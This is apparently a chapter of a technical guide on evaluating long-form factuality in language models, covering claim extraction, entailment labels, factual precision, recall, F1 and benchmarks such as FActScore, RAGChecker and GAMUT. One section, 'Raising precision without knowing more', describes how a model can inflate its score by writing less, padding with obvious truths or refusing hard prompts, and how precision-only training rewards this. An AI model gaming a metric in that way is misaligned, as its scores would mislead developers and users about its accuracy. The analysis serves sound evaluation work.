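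Two different dates contradict each other only if they refer to the same event. For example, a company could open its first shop in 1850 and incorporate in 1920.

Plain reversals seem to be fairly easy for recent models. When Demir and Canbaz changed a court's decision from "affirmed" to "reversed", the seven models labelled 96% of the claims correctly. Accuracy fell to 80% on claims that the court had declined to address a particular argument, when the decision never mentions that argument. It is easy to confuse a text that reports an omission with one that doesn't mention the subject. Accuracy was lower still, at 72%, on claims that added a citation to a case the decision never cited.

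Partial support is a problem when a mostly correct text contains one wrong detail. In a set of news summaries, Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, compared with 21 for the decision model alone. In many of the cases that only the full system got right, it found the error by reading the summary one sentence at a time. Because of the same strictness, the system accepted only 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, compared with 88% for the decision model. It often rejected a fair paraphrase or a claim with one trivial detail missing.

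Some checkers use a fourth label, "partially supported", for these cases. Eliav and colleagues avoid it because it doesn't show whether the source contradicts the rest of the claim or just doesn't mention it. Splitting the claim further gives more information.

Small checkers have the most trouble when they must combine several facts. On Seo and colleagues' examples from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, MiniCheck scored 89.8 and o1 with worked examples scored 93.2. The gap was much larger on HoVer, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles (MiniCheck scored 74.9 and o1 85.3), and on CoverBench, which includes tables and other complex material (59.3 and 75.1). Training can reduce this weakness. When Seo and colleagues added 25,200 artificial multi-step examples to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model, its score rose from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer and from 58.5 to 66.0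 on CoverBench.

### When two labels are enough

Two labels, entailed and not entailed, are enough to compute factual precision. They also make annotation easier, because annotators don't have to decide whether a claim contradicts the text or only goes beyond it. They may be all an evaluator needs to judge whether a summary is faithful to its reference text.

An evaluator needs three labels to treat false claims differently from unverified ones, as factual correctness requires. The neutral label also shows which claims to search for again, and whether a model's low precision comes from conflicts with the reference or from material the reference doesn't cover.

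Asking for three labels can be useful even if the evaluator later merges "neutral" and "contradicted" for a two-label score. In Eliav and colleagues' smaller test, labelling the parts of a claim "neutral" or "contradicted" instead of "not supported" raised average accuracy on the final two-label verdict by 1.7 points. They suggest that making this distinction leads the model to read the source more closely. An evaluator who starts with only two labels would also have to check the claims again to find out which unsupported ones the source contradicts.

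## Computing factual precision and reading it

Once the checker has labelled every claim, the evaluator can compute factual precision with a single division. The evaluator still has to decide how to combine several responses, how to treat refusals and whether to give some claims more weight. These choices can change which model scores higher.

### A ten-claim example

For one response, let E, C and N be the numbers of entailed, contradicted and neutral claims, and let T be their total. The abstention rate describes a whole set of responses.

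- factual precision = E / T
- contradiction rate = C / T
- neutral rate = N / T
- abstention rate = responses without any claims / all responses

This abstention rate comes from Hu and colleagues, who count a response as an abstention if the extractor finds no claims in it. This definition includes refusals, but it also includes answers that contain only opinions.

Suppose a response makes ten claims, and the reference corpus entails six, contradicts one and leaves three neutral.

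| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 6 / 10 | 0.60 |
| Precision among settled claims | 6 / (6 + 1) | 0.86 |
| Contradiction rate | 1 / 10 | 0.10 |
| Neutral rate | 3 / 10 | 0.30 |
| Plus-one, zero, minus-one score | (6 − 1) / 10 | 0.50 |
| One-error rule | One contradicted claim | Fails |

Precision among settled claims excludes the neutral ones. This helps when the corpus contains little about a subject, but a response with one entailed claim and nine neutral ones would score 100%.

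Hu and colleagues suggest the plus-one, zero, minus-one score for anyone who wants a single number. It equals precision minus the contradiction rate, so a contradicted claim lowers the score more than a neutral one does. Different mixes of labels can give the same score. A response with five entailed and five neutral claims also scores 0.50, though none of its claims contradict the corpus. The one-error rule is the strictest measure, and long responses are more likely to fail it.

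### Averaging responses or pooling claims

Suppose the model writes a second response with only two claims, both entailed. Its precision is 1.00, and the average precision of the two responses is (0.60 + 1.00) / 2, or 0.80. If the evaluator instead pools the claims from both responses, eight of the twelve are entailed, so precision is 0.67.

The average describes the accuracy of a typical response, while the pooled figure gives the chance that a claim picked at random from the output is supported. Averaging gives each claim in the short response five times the weight of a claim in the long one. Min et al. and Hu et al. both average over responses, so if their scores are compared with pooled ones, a difference in the calculation could look like a difference between models.

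### Refusals

If the model refuses a third prompt, that response has no claims, so its precision is undefined. Min and colleagues leave refusals out of the average, so the score stays at 0.80. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) propose a *utility score* that counts a refusal as zero when the model should have answered. The three responses then average (0.60 + 1.00 + 0) / 3, or 0.53. When the model should refuse, a refusal scores one and any other response scores zero. An example is a request to describe the meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who never lived at the same time.

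The choice noticeably affects the results Min and colleagues obtained from human annotators. PerplexityAI in this table is a chatbot that searches the web.

| Model | Prompts answered | FActScore | With refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 71.5% | 64.9% |

ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT falls from 15.8 points to 7.7 when refusals count as zero instead of being left out. Leaving them out favours a model that declines the hard prompts. Counting them as zero gives a refusal the same score as an entirely wrong answer, so guessing instead of refusing can't lower a model's score. The abstention rate therefore belongs next to the score under either rule.

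FActScore also counts claims that don't answer the prompt as failures. Annotators marked 14.8% of PerplexityAI's material as irrelevant, often because the system had copied unrelated search results. Without these claims, PerplexityAI would score about 85% instead of 71.5%, so treating the lower score as a measure of false statements would overstate how many it made.

### Omissions and important claims

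Precision doesn't measure omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision. It describes her exclusion from the line of succession but omits how she returned to it and became queen.

FActScore also gives every claim the same weight. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on 6,733 prompts. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph for each prompt and then made two altered copies, one that omits the most important information and one that gets it wrong. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the normal answer names the Apache and the false copy names the Sioux.

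Wanner and colleagues then had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it was true. They measure the precision of the vital claims alone and also report the share of answers with at least one unsupported vital claim. These results are for questions with a single right answer.

| Measure | Normal | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
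|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision of vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

A normal answer contained about 22 claims, of which only four were vital, so getting the key fact wrong lowered FActScore by six points and the score on the vital claims by 24. Removing the key fact changed each score by less than one point, so detecting the omission requires a measure of recall.

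The advantage was much smaller for open-ended prompts such as biographies. Precision of the vital claims fell from 82.7% to 75.4%, while FActScore fell from 83.6% to 78.8%. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in these answers vital, probably because a biography has no single most important fact.

The flag for an unsupported vital claim is also imprecise. It marked 45% of the unaltered answers to the single-answer questions, although some of those answers may have been wrong to begin with. GPT-4o wrote, altered, labelled and checked all the answers. Wanner and colleagues leave open how to set weights that match what users care about.

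*VetScore* weights each claim in a veterinary answer by the harm it could cause if it were wrong. A language model rates that harm from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient), and the method raises the rating to the power 2.426, which gives weights from 1 to about 50. The score is the total weight of the supported claims divided by the total weight of all claims. If an answer has four supported claims rated 1 and one unsupported drug dose rated 5, its factual precision is 80%, but its VetScore is about 7%. This weighting makes sense where a wrong dose can kill an animal, but it would be hard to apply to a biography, where few errors harm anyone directly.

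### True claims that add up to a false account

A text can also mislead when every claim in it has support. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a biography of Dick Hanley, written by Llama 2 13B, that gives his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer of that name and the death year to another Dick Hanley, known for American football. Wikipedia supports each claim, so precision is 100%, but the man in the biography never existed.

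Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, 4.6 on average. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages retrieved for the name and asked for a biography. Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, works in three steps.

1. Group the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
2. Find the Wikipedia article that fits each group best.
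3. Check all the claims in a group against that article only.

Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore and lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept its individual claims accurate, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between the people.

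The names were chosen to be ambiguous, so the gaps would be smaller on ordinary prompts. An automatic version of D-FActScore detected only part of the problem, giving Llama 86.4% when human evaluators gave it 78.4%. The method also depends on a corpus with a separate article for each person. On the open web, the evaluator would first have to work out which pages describe the same person.

A summary can also mislead by changing the order of true events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, although each event did happen.

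Their test set, MontageLie, contains 1,303 source texts from television transcripts and books, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and the researchers shuffled the events. The model then wrote a new summary in the shuffled order, adding one event at a time. People reviewed 200 of these new summaries and found that almost all changed the meaning but kept the individual events intact.

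Zheng and colleagues used AUC-ROC to measure how well each method separated correct summaries from shuffled ones. AUC-ROC is the chance that a correct summary scores higher than a shuffled one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%, and AlignScore, which checks one sentence at a time, reached 56.6%. GPT-4o-mini reached 64.2% when it judged the whole summary at once.

Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, separates claims about events from descriptions, then compares the order of the supported events in the summary with their order in the source:

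DoveScore = α × (precision of event claims) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (precision of descriptions)

Here α is the share of claims that describe events, and the order score is the share of event pairs in the right order. Suppose a summary has six events and two descriptions, all supported, but five of the 15 event pairs are in the wrong order. Then α is 0.75 and the order score is 0.67, so DoveScore is 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25, or 0.75, compared with a plain precision of 1.00.

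DoveScore reached 65.3% on MontageLie, far above FActScore but only a point above the simple whole-text judgment. When the shuffling was slight, it did a little worse than the best whole-text judge. Sorting events is evidently hard for GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might do better. For a narrative, it is sensible to check the claims and also have a model or a person read the whole text against the source.

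### Raising precision without knowing more

A model can score higher by changing what it writes, without learning anything. The table applies some of these changes to the ten-claim response.

| Change | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Repeat the six supported claims | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Add ten obvious truths | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Keep only two supported claims | 2 of 2 | 100% |
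| Refuse to answer | None | No score |

A model can raise its precision by writing less, even if it can't separate its true claims from its false ones. Min and colleagues found that precision was markedly lower in the later parts of biographies than at the start, so a model that stops early tends to score higher. A model can also raise its precision by refusing prompts about rarely mentioned people, where its claims are more often false. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. If half the prompts were about each group, it would score 48% by answering all of them and 80% by refusing those about the rarest people.

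Ravichander and colleagues checked whether the software packages used in model-written programs exist. In an extreme case, Alpaca 7B invented no packages, but it also rarely wrote a useful program.

The code that Min (2023) released for FActScore includes a penalty for short answers. It multiplies the precision of an answer with *n* claims by e^(1 − 10/*n*) when *n* is ten or less. The multiplier is 1 for ten claims, 0.37 for five and 0.018 for two. In the earlier example, the two-claim response's score falls from 1.00 to 0.018, which lowers the average of the two responses from 0.80 to 0.31.

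This is a harsh result for a two-claim answer to a simple question. The penalty also stops at ten claims, or about two sentences, so it doesn't encourage a full answer. A model could avoid it by adding eight obvious truths to the two-claim answer. FActScore's original definition has no such penalty, but the code applies it by default, so anyone publishing a score should state the setting. The code also returns the score without the penalty.

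Repetition and padding need a different remedy. *TriQua* counts each repeated triple or qualifier only once, although a reworded repeat might still count twice. Core, a 2025 method by Jiang and colleagues, filters the claims before scoring them. According to Wanner and colleagues, it selects claims for their uniqueness and informativeness. A perfect filter would remove the repeated claims and the obvious truths in the table, returning precision to 60%, but it would not help with short answers or refusals.

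Filtering can also remove claims that matter. *VetScore* cites a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which Core often omitted claims from medical text. Omitting a false claim raises precision. For this reason, *VetScore* does not filter claims and instead gives trivial ones low weights to limit their effect.

The simplest safeguard is to publish more than one number. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims along with FActScore. Their automatic results for two open models show why:

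| Model | FActScore | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 13B | 47.7% | 100% | 16.6 | 8 |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.6% | 76.6% | 50.9 | 24 |

The last column is the score multiplied by the number of claims. The two models have almost the same precision, but Vicuna's answers contain about three times as many claims of both kinds, supported and unsupported. Vicuna also refused nearly a quarter of the prompts. Which model is more useful depends on whether the reader can tolerate the extra errors.

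### Precision as a training target

These shortcuts matter more if a developer trains a model to raise its score. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned language models to be more factual in open-ended writing without human labels, which are expensive to collect. Automatic scores make this training affordable, but their weaknesses carry over into it. If the reward is precision alone, a model can increase it by writing less, refusing more often or sticking to safe generalities.

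Magomere and colleagues' extractor, which learned to extract fewer claims, is only indirect evidence of this, since it splits text instead of answering questions.

A lower error rate after training is therefore ambiguous, so the developer should also compare the number of supported claims per prompt, counting refusals as zero. If that number hasn't fallen, brevity and refusals can't explain the improvement, though padding still might.

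### Error rates that developers publish

OpenAI's chart for the earlier GPT-5 models is the more informative of its two sets of ChatGPT error rates, because it also gives the number of correct statements per response, which can be used to estimate the number of wrong ones. The estimates below assume that the error rate was calculated over the statements from all responses together.

| Model | Error rate | Correct statements per response | Wrong statements per response (estimated) |
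|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 1.1 |

An average response from o3 contained 1.8 more correct statements than one from gpt-5-main, and about 0.5 more wrong ones. So about one in five of the additional statements was wrong, a higher rate than either model's average. A user who checks every statement might still prefer o3, but one who doesn't would probably be better off with gpt-5-main.

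These figures don't show how often a model declined to answer, how serious its errors were or what its answers left out. An error rate also doesn't separate false statements from unsupported ones unless the developer explains how it treated neutral claims.

The measured hallucination rate also depends on the choice of prompts. Ravichander and colleagues found that GPT-4 hallucinated between 4% and 86% of its claims, depending on the task. An accurate average over ordinary ChatGPT traffic can therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for someone who mainly asks for scientific references.

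## Computing factual recall and reading it

To measure what an answer leaves out, the evaluator needs a list of the facts the answer should contain and a way to tell whether the answer states each one. Published error rates and factual precision do not measure these omissions.

### Reversing the entailment test

Recall reverses the test used for precision by checking whether the output supports each fact in the reference fact set.

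factual recall = reference facts that the output entails / all reference facts

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) uses a strict version of this test. The checker must take the fact as true and decide whether a careful reader with only the output would be confident of it. It may combine several sentences of the output but may not use outside knowledge.

A specific statement entails a vaguer one but not the reverse, so vague output does better on precision than on recall. If the reference article dates the first ascent of Kilimanjaro to 1889 and the output dates it to the 1880s, the article entails the output's claim, which counts as supported. But "the 1880s" does not entail "1889", so the output has not covered that fact.

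In the ten-claim example, the corpus entailed six claims, for a precision of 0.60. Suppose the reference set has fifteen facts and the response states six of them. The response's recall is then 6/15, or 0.40. Both numerators are six here, but they can differ because a supported claim may state a fact outside the reference set, and one claim may cover two facts.

*F1* combines the two scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 / 1.00 = 0.48

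F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two scores. A response with two supported claims, both on the list of reference facts, has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.13. Its F1 is 0.24, while an ordinary average would give it 0.57.

For a set of responses, the evaluator can average the F1 scores or compute one F1 from the average precision and recall. The two results can differ widely. Suppose one response has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.20, and another has the reverse. Average precision and average recall are both 0.60, which gives an F1 of 0.60, but each response has an F1 of 0.33, so the average of the F1 scores is 0.33.

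### Why the whole corpus cannot be the denominator

A larger reference corpus usually makes precision easier to judge, because more claims can be checked against it, but it would make recall meaningless. If an article contains 200 facts, a response that states six of them has a recall of 3%. Adding nine articles with 200 different facts each would lower that to 0.3%, and measured against all of Wikipedia, every response would have a recall of about zero.

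The evaluator therefore has to choose which facts matter. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) consider it practically impossible to identify one definite set of facts that a response should include.

Which facts belong on the list depends on the question and the length requested. "How high is Kilimanjaro?" needs one fact, so a one-sentence answer can have full recall. "Tell me about Kilimanjaro" might need fifteen. If the user asks for fifty words and only six of the fifteen facts fit, no response can score above 0.40. The evaluator should either draw up the list with that length in mind or compare only responses written to the same limit.

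### Using a gold answer

The simplest list of reference claims comes from splitting up a gold answer, if it is long enough. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to evaluate systems that search a document collection and answer from the passages they find. Precision is the share of the response's claims that the gold answer entails, and recall is the share of the gold answer's claims that the response entails.

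They tested eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten domains, pairing two search methods (BM25 and the meaning-based E5-Mistral) with four language models. The table shows four of the eight. Its last two columns give the share of gold-answer claims that the retrieved passages contained, and the share of those retrieved claims that the model then stated.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Found by the search | Then stated |
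|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-4 | 61.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 61.4% |
| E5-Mistral, GPT-4 | 62.0% | 53.0% | 52.7% | 83.5% | 60.4% |
| BM25, Llama 3 70B | 59.1% | 44.9% | 46.3% | 74.0% | 56.2% |
| E5-Mistral, Llama 3 70B | 60.6% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 83.5% | 57.6% |

The last two columns help to separate omissions caused by the search from those caused by the model. In the best system, E5-Mistral with GPT-4, the search missed 16.5% of the gold-answer claims. GPT-4 then left out about 40% of the claims it received, or roughly a third of all gold-answer claims. GPT-4 therefore seems to have caused about twice as many omissions as the search did.

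Scoring against a gold answer penalises true additions, as in the River Yarra example, so the precision figures here are probably too low. Recall also depends on what the gold answer's author chose to include. In six of the ten domains, which supplied 2,780 of the questions, GPT-4 had expanded short gold answers into long ones. GPT-4 also had the highest recall of the four models with either search method. It may be the best of them, but its recall may also be higher because the gold answers contain the kind of detail it tends to include.

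### Using a target number

SAFE, the method that checks claims with Google, avoids writing a list. The evaluator chooses a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain. If S is the number of supported claims in the response, then:

recall at K = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

Combining this with precision gives *F1@K*. The ten-claim response has six supported claims and a precision of 0.60, but its F1@K depends heavily on K:

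| K | Recall at K | F1@K |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 32 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *VeriFact* to using the same K for every question. When K is 32, a response that states all five facts needed to answer a simple question gets a recall of 16%, while one that states 32 of the 100 facts needed for a complex question gets 100%.

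*Only Say What You Know* (2026), following VeriScore, instead sets K to the median number of supported claims across all models' responses in a subject area. About half of the responses then reach full recall by construction. The score also depends on which other models are compared, since replacing a concise model with a wordy one can raise K and lower the other models' recall.

The main problem with this kind of recall is that it measures quantity, whatever the value of K. Six supported claims about a person's minor awards count as much as six about the main events of their life. The score also can't identify what is missing. F1@K is easy to compute and works for any prompt, but it is better read as a measure of how much supported material a response contains than of how complete the response is.

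### Drawing the facts from retrieved documents

Jafari and colleagues build a separate list for each question:

1. Search Wikipedia or the web for documents that bear on the question.
2. Have a language model extract short factual statements from each passage.
3. Group near-duplicates and keep one statement from each group.
4. Have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic.
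5. Rank the facts by these ratings and, if the list is too long, keep only the top ones.
6. Check whether the response covers each fact.

The ratings also allow a weighted recall. Each rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the fact's weight is α × relevance + β × salience, where α and β set the influence of each rating. Then:

weighted recall = total weight of the covered facts / total weight of all facts

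Suppose α and β are both 1, and five of the fifteen facts in the example get 5 on both ratings while the other ten get 2 on both. The important facts then weigh 2 each and the minor ones 0.5 each, for a total of 15. A response that covers all five important facts and one minor one has a weighted recall of 10.5/15, or 0.70, while one that covers six minor facts has a weighted recall of 3/15, or 0.20. Both have an unweighted recall of 0.40.

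The weights are only as good as the relevance and salience ratings, which may overlap. The paper defines salience in terms of the topic, independent of how any document words a fact, but the rating prompt is about how important the fact is for answering the query, which is close to relevance.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact questions and 200 prompts from LongForm, a collection in which a language model wrote prompts to fit existing documents. Each cell below gives precision, then unweighted recall, in percent.

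| Model | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 / 5.0 | 35.9 / 30.3 | 22.7 / 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 / 9.9 | 34.4 / 31.8 | 27.7 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3 / 3.0 | 36.5 / 34.7 | 20.1 / 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 / 4.8 | 35.5 / 37.9 | 20.7 / 6.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3 / 9.1 | 38.6 / 42.6 | 33.4 / 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 / 10.9 | 28.6 / 44.4 | 24.5 / 8.3 |

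The paper concludes that models generally do much better on precision than on recall. The table supports this clearly only for LongForm. On biographies the gap is just three to five points, and on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. (The paper's text also gives GPT-4o-mini an F1 of 44.4% on LongFact, while its table has 36.8%.)

The biography results, with precision of only 6–14%, are hard to believe as a measure of the models' accuracy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, also used a set of 183 names from Min and colleagues' biography task and found that GPT-4o's precision was above 90%. They checked claims against a Wikipedia page, then searched Google for any that the page did not support. GPT-4o is a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, but that can hardly explain a difference of more than 75 points.

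A more likely explanation is that the retrieved documents provided too little evidence. The biographies contained roughly 28 to 38 claims each, while the documents yielded an average of 11.4 reference facts. Across all the models and datasets, the most common label was "not supported", the label a checker should return when the passages don't mention a claim.

The same documents supply the reference facts, so poor retrieval can distort recall too. If the search returns passages about minor episodes in a person's life, a good biography will miss most of the reference facts. If it returns too few passages, there will be few reference facts and recall may be too high. The low recall on biographies is therefore weak evidence that the models left out what a reader would want.

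The models covered the few facts ranked most important more reliably than the full list. This may be the right behaviour for a short answer.

### Three ways to find what is missing

Dejl and colleagues also take the reference facts from a set of background texts, but they compare three ways of identifying the missing ones.

The first follows the entailment method closely. A language model splits the response and the texts into statements, removes those irrelevant to the question, and tests pairs of statements for entailment. A statement from the texts counts as covered if any statement in the response entails it, directly or through other statements. The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 510 for ten response statements and fifteen text statements to 15,900 for 30 and 100.

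The second method turns the content into questions, answers each one separately from the response and from the reference texts, and compares the answers. The third gives a language model the original question, the reference texts and the response in a single prompt and asks it to list the covered and missing facts.

People checked 50 outputs from each method. The entailment method was fully correct in 48% of cases, the question method in 66% and the single prompt in 88%. Dejl and colleagues think the entailment method did badly because it compares statements without their context. Its poor result matters here because this method is the closest of the three to running a precision checker in reverse. The question method's results varied least when the underlying language model changed.

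Five open models then answered 500 questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. Each model received three relevant texts and was told to answer comprehensively. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, had a recall of 71% by the question method and 83% by the single prompt. Both methods ranked the same models best and worst. The question method probably gave lower scores because it split the texts into more facts, so recall figures from different methods aren't comparable, just as precision figures from different extractors aren't.

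The quality of the texts matters as well. If one of them contains a false statement, a response loses recall by leaving it out.

### Lists from models and from people

Liu and colleagues collected reference facts from answers to 1,096 questions. For 649 questions that people had put to chatbots, the researchers asked four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B) to respond, checked the claims using Google, and pooled the supported ones. The other 447 questions came from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics, and their reference facts came from popular answers that people had written. Each Reddit question needed at least two answers of 70 words or more with more than 35 upvotes each.

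The choice of list had a far larger effect on recall than the choice of model:

| Model | Precision, chatbot questions | Precision, Reddit questions | Recall, model-written list | Recall, Reddit list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 80.7% | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3% | 75.4% | 69.4% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 123B | 85.2% | 77.9% | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.0% | 78.0% | 64.1% | 16.3% |

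Liu and colleagues warn that recall on the model-written list may be too high for the four models that helped write it. This can't be the main reason for the gap, because recall also fell by about 50 points for Mistral and Qwen, which didn't contribute to the list.

They attribute the gap to the greater diversity of human answers. Language models tend to choose similar facts, so a list of facts from four models' answers fits a fifth model's answer well. People bring in examples, side issues and specialist knowledge. Some of that material is valuable, but a popular Reddit answer can contain digressions that a good answer doesn't need. A recall of 17% could therefore mean that the response is poor or that the list is too long. To find out, the evaluator could ask people which of the missing facts they would have wanted.

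These F1 scores are also not comparable with RAGChecker's. GPT-4o's overall F1 of 64.4% is calculated from its average precision (83.3%) and average recall (52.4%). The same calculation for RAGChecker's best system, with average precision of 62.0% and average recall of 53.0%, would give 57.1%. Its reported F1 is 52.7%, so it must be an average of F1 scores from separate results.

### Matching each fact to the output

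The evaluator then has to check whether the output contains each fact on the list, and word matching is unreliable for this. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of a question about influential European film directors. Word matching can miss Federico Fellini when a response calls him "Il Maestro", and it can mistake a mention of "Bergman Jr." for Ingmar Bergman.

A fact may also need several claims from the output, and even ten claims form 1,023 possible combinations. LongRecall narrows the search in stages:

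1. Split the output into self-contained facts at the same level of detail as the reference list.
2. For each reference fact, find the output facts with the most similar wording.
3. Ask a language model whether one of these, or a small group of them, entails the reference fact. If so, mark it covered and stop.
4. Otherwise, find output facts with a similar meaning and repeat the entailment check.
5. If that fails too, mark the reference fact uncovered.

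Ardestani and colleagues compared this procedure with word matching and with a single prompt that contained both full lists. The correct answers in QAMPARI and RoMQA are lists of people, places or things, averaging 13 and 108 items respectively, while those in ExpertQA are paragraphs on specialist subjects. The table gives the F1 of the matching decisions on 900 sampled cases, so it measures how well each method matches items, not how complete the responses are. The labels treated as correct came from a Llama model that agreed well with human annotators.

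| Matcher | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

LongRecall did best on all three, but its scores were much lower on specialist paragraphs. In a check of 50 difficult cases from each dataset, most errors came from the entailment step. Gemini accepted false matches in 28% of cases, often because the output was less specific than the reference fact. Qwen did so in 6–14% of cases but rejected more valid paraphrases. The earlier search for similar facts caused a miss in only 2–4% of cases.

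The Qwen and Gemini versions have almost the same F1 on ExpertQA but would give very different recall estimates. Qwen's matches had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.44, so it produced about 59 matches for every 100 true ones. Gemini's had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.54, so it produced about 104. If these rates held, a response with a true recall of 50% would score about 30% with Qwen and about 52% with Gemini. Gemini's estimate would be close only because its false matches roughly offset the ones it missed, and its list of missing facts would still be unreliable.

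The single prompt did best in Dejl and colleagues' manual check but performed poorly here. The models and tasks were different, and length probably matters too. When given two long lists in one prompt, Gemini often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to the output. Dejl and colleagues also found that their single prompt missed equivalent statements in long texts. A single prompt looks reasonable for a short list, but a long list seems to need a separate check for each fact.

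### Questions without a fixed list

Liu and colleagues removed questions with many equally good answers, such as one asking for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because nobody could compile a complete set of acceptable facts. This keeps the scores meaningful but leaves out a common type of request.

In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues offer one way around this problem by measuring how many aspects of a topic the supported claims address. A response then does not need to state any particular fact to cover an aspect.

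In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) keep a list of checks but allow for alternatives. If seven dishes use an ingredient, the main check might require any two of them, and each dish named earns some extra credit. For a process, one check covers the order of the steps. Their test set, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses, and about 15 checks per question. They found that 98% of the questions needed more than a list of separate facts.

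GAMUT also separates an omission from a contradiction. Within each of three levels of importance, the score is:

(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

If a response meets six of fifteen checks and misses nine, it scores 0.40, the same as plain recall. If it contradicts three of those nine, the score falls to (6 − 6)/(6 + 6 + 6), or zero. The final score gives the most important level a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.3 and 0.1.

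| Model | GAMUT score | Checks missing | Checks contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

Some of the shortfall comes from failing to recognise the object in the photograph. When the question named the object, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7%.

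Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and checks, which people then revised, and it judged the responses. The ranking was the same when Claude Opus 4.8 judged them instead, so Gemini does not seem to have favoured its own answers. But both judges used the same checks, so the comparison can't show whether those checks favour facts that Gemini models tend to mention.

### What low recall means

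Low recall means that facts are missing, not that the output contains hallucinations. In an example from Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B was asked why English was not the official language of the United States. It replied that English was the most widely used language but had no official status at the federal level. Every claim had support, so precision was 100%, but recall was 34% because the response never explained why.

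A refusal is the extreme case. It contains no hallucinations, but its recall is zero.

Some facts are uncovered because the response gets them wrong. If a response dates the first ascent of Kilimanjaro to 1887, it fails to cover the correct year, 1889, and the same mistake lowers precision. Plain recall counts this the same as leaving the date out. In Chen and colleagues' results, omissions were far more common than errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed about seven checks for each one it contradicted, and Llama 3.2 11B missed about eight.

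### The trade-off with precision

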